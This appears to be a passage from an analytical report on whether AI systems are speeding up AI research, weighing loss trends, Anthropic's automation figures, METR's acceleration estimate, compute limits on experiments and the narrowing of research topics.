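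Unlike a test score, which can't rise above perfect, loss can keep measuring improvement until a model predicts as well as possible. But it reflects everything that went into a model, including more computing and data, so a faster fall may not come from better research. OpenAI measured loss on code, so some of the fall may also have come from training newer models on more code.

One possible explanation for the timing has little to do with AIs doing research. A user of LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026. That would have let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once and catch up on computing power. Loss would then fall steeply for a while before slowing to roughly its old rate. If loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027,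 this backlog will no longer be a good explanation.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so following only the loss would have missed one of the largest advances of recent years.

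In 2026 the mismatch is reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability show no break to match the one in the loss data. To explain this difference, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer answers. AI progress has accelerated sevenfold or hardly at all since February, depending on the measure.

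### How much of the research AI does

AI wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The company also reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* collects these figures, along with some failures. For example, GPT-6 could not solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

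The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that existing tests mostly cover software engineering, not choosing which ideas to pursue. They propose that companies also track how many researchers they have, how those researchers spend their time, and what share of research spending goes to computing and other capital instead of people. If that share rises, machines are probably taking over work that people used to do.

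Anthropic also reported that each contributor now adds eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this probably makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A comment on Kwa's post works from the opposite assumption, that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, if coding took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would then fill all of the researcher's time.

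An eightfold increase means either that the other work is not such a strict limit or that much of the new code is of little use. There is some evidence for the second possibility. METR found in March 2026 that the people in charge of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard coding test (METR, *Notes*).

Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated vary. In February 2026 Kwa published a simple model that predicts 99% automation in about 2032. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published seven months later, extrapolates the length of the tasks AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every three months. On that trend, AI will be able to do research projects that take people several months by mid-2028. But people may still be needed to decide which projects are worth doing.

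### A measured speed-up at Anthropic

The best measurement of the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on its models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup. They were confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain the speedup.

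These estimates are uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the tests, and is 1.4-fold when the data include models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025. AI systems in 2024 were too weak to have sped up OpenAI's research much, so Anthropic may simply have gained from the training method behind reasoning models a year later.

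Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports part of this account. Three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but the fourth did not. The fourth uses a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers have trained their models for less heavily. Some of the acceleration may therefore have come from developers shifting effort towards the kinds of task that most tests contain.

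More computing for experiments could also explain part of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

AI would have to raise research labour 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress on its own. But a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing for them. If labour and computing both doubled, the pace would also double, and labour would account for only 55% of the acceleration. Hiring more people would lower AI's share further, and Tadepalli estimates that it is below half.

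A calculation of research productivity has to include computing as an input, whatever the reason for buying it. This is true even if the company bought the computing because of AI, in which case it is fair to say that AI caused the whole increase.

### What a reversal would require

Research productivity in AI rises only if the pace of progress grows by a larger factor than total research effort, which includes human researchers, AI systems doing research, and computing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that effort has roughly tripled each year, so the pace of progress would have had to more than triple each year for productivity to rise. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has also roughly tripled each year, which is a roughly constant pace of progress.

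Efficiency that triples every year grows at a constant rate, so if effort also triples every year, growth per unit of effort falls by two-thirds a year, compared with 6.8% a year for chips. The faster fall does not mean that AI is exceptionally hard to improve, because each doubling of efficiency takes only about twice the effort of the one before. For the whole American economy, each doubling of TFP takes roughly nine times as much effort as the one before.

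The recent accelerations can be compared with the same growth in effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline for METR's comparison as March 2024 to October 2025. The midpoint of that period is about 16 months before the midpoint of the following 12 months, and effort that triples annually grows about 4.3-fold in 16 months. For OpenAI's loss figures, the midpoints of the two periods are about two years apart, which gives about ninefold growth.

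| Measure | Increase in the pace of progress | Increase in effort, if it tripled each year | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, central estimate | 2-fold | 4.3-fold | fell by about half |
| Anthropic's models, highest estimate | 2.9-fold | 4.3-fold | fell by about a third |
| With other companies' models | 1.4-fold | 4.3-fold | fell by about two-thirds |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7-fold | 9-fold | fell by about a fifth |

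These figures are rough, since they apply an estimate for the industry to single companies. If effort at OpenAI only doubled each year, it grew fourfold in two years, and research productivity measured by loss rose by about 75%. Converting loss into an equivalent amount of computing would make the acceleration larger than sevenfold, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of computing. However, OpenAI's use of AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, so total effort may have more than tripled.

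On present evidence, AI has made AI research faster but has probably not made each unit of effort more productive. METR's finding is what one would expect if AI systems simply add to the research workforce.

Doubts about AI's role make a reversal more likely. Davidson makes a similar point in *Updates from METR report* (2026). If AI added little to research labour, the faster progress must have come from somewhere else, such as the high returns to reinforcement learning. A new training method can raise research productivity for a time, as the transistor did in electronics after the vacuum tube, but a temporary rise would not show that AI researchers had reversed the longer decline.

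### Computing as a limit on experiments

Computing may limit AI research because the research is experimental. Someone with an idea for a better algorithm has to train models to find out whether it works. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a developer with today's computing could run the equivalent of millions of expert researchers, if expert-level systems needed no more computing to run than current ones. But they would all have to share the same computers for their experiments.

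The limit would be strictest if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If the largest training run becomes ten times as big and experiments must too, the same computers can run only a tenth as many. More efficient algorithms don't solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing each experiment needs but also let the largest training run achieve more, which experiments then have to match. The limited data available suggest that, in that case, better software could not produce an intelligence explosion without more chips.

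The reply is that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments, as they already do, and that AI systems doing research might extrapolate better or choose their experiments more carefully. Nobody outside the companies knows how often this works. Small experiments could also mislead. In Davidson's example, a design barely helps small models, so researchers might discard it before they saw what it could do in larger ones.

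Davidson argues that the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the most pessimistic view, in which extra research labour hardly helps because computing is already the limit. This conclusion would follow if labour had grown while computing for experiments stayed the same. If Tadepalli is right that both probably grew together, the speed-up is much weaker evidence of what labour can achieve alone. Davidson agrees that computing could still become a limit later.

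Tadepalli's formula can't resolve the question either, because it assumes that the pace of progress has no limit. Under the formula, with computing fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour raises the pace about 13-fold, and a large enough increase could raise it to any level. In a model where every idea needs a fixed amount of computing, the same hundredfold increase might have almost no effect. The two models can fit a modest speed-up equally well but give very different predictions for a large one.

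The historical estimates may also be too optimistic because they come from years when computing grew quickly. For three branches of AI research, the central estimates are high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation, but in two of them the 90% range includes values too low for that. If some of the progress credited to software research depended on growth in computing, that research would achieve less with a fixed number of chips than the estimates suggest.

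The largest training runs also take time, sometimes three months or more, and extra researchers don't shorten them. Companies can improve an existing model in the meantime, as they do with reinforcement learning, and more efficient training would let them reach a given level of capability sooner. But neither removes the delay if researchers need the result of one large run to design the next.

### Narrowing attention

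Adding researchers may also achieve less if they all work on the same thing. Lu and colleagues measured how unevenly 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 were spread over keywords. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly everything. The coefficient stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

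Lu and colleagues then treated each noun that appeared regularly in abstracts as an idea, and tracked how many were in use. The number grew after two breakthroughs, the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012 and the Transformer in 2017. Both times it levelled off and then declined, more sharply after the Transformer. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after advances in microscopy and in AI that predicts the shapes of proteins.

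They conclude that a breakthrough attracts so many researchers that too few are left to develop the alternatives that might lead to the next one. As in the crowded fields that Chu and Evans studied, the same number of researchers might then achieve more by spreading out.

The narrowing seems real, but the evidence that it slows progress is weaker. A noun can fall out of use because people solved the problem it names or gave the problem a new name. Lu and colleagues took their data from a database in December 2025, when some of that year's papers were probably still missing, and they say it is too early to judge the period since 2022. They also studied published papers, while much of the recent progress came from companies that keep some of their best methods secret. AI improved rapidly after 2017, while attention was narrowing, so any harm to progress has yet to appear in the tests.

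Duplicated effort could be a larger problem once AI does most of the research. A company that runs a million copies of one model may get a million researchers with the same training and similar taste in ideas. They would be more likely than a million people to try the same things, so doubling their number might add little.
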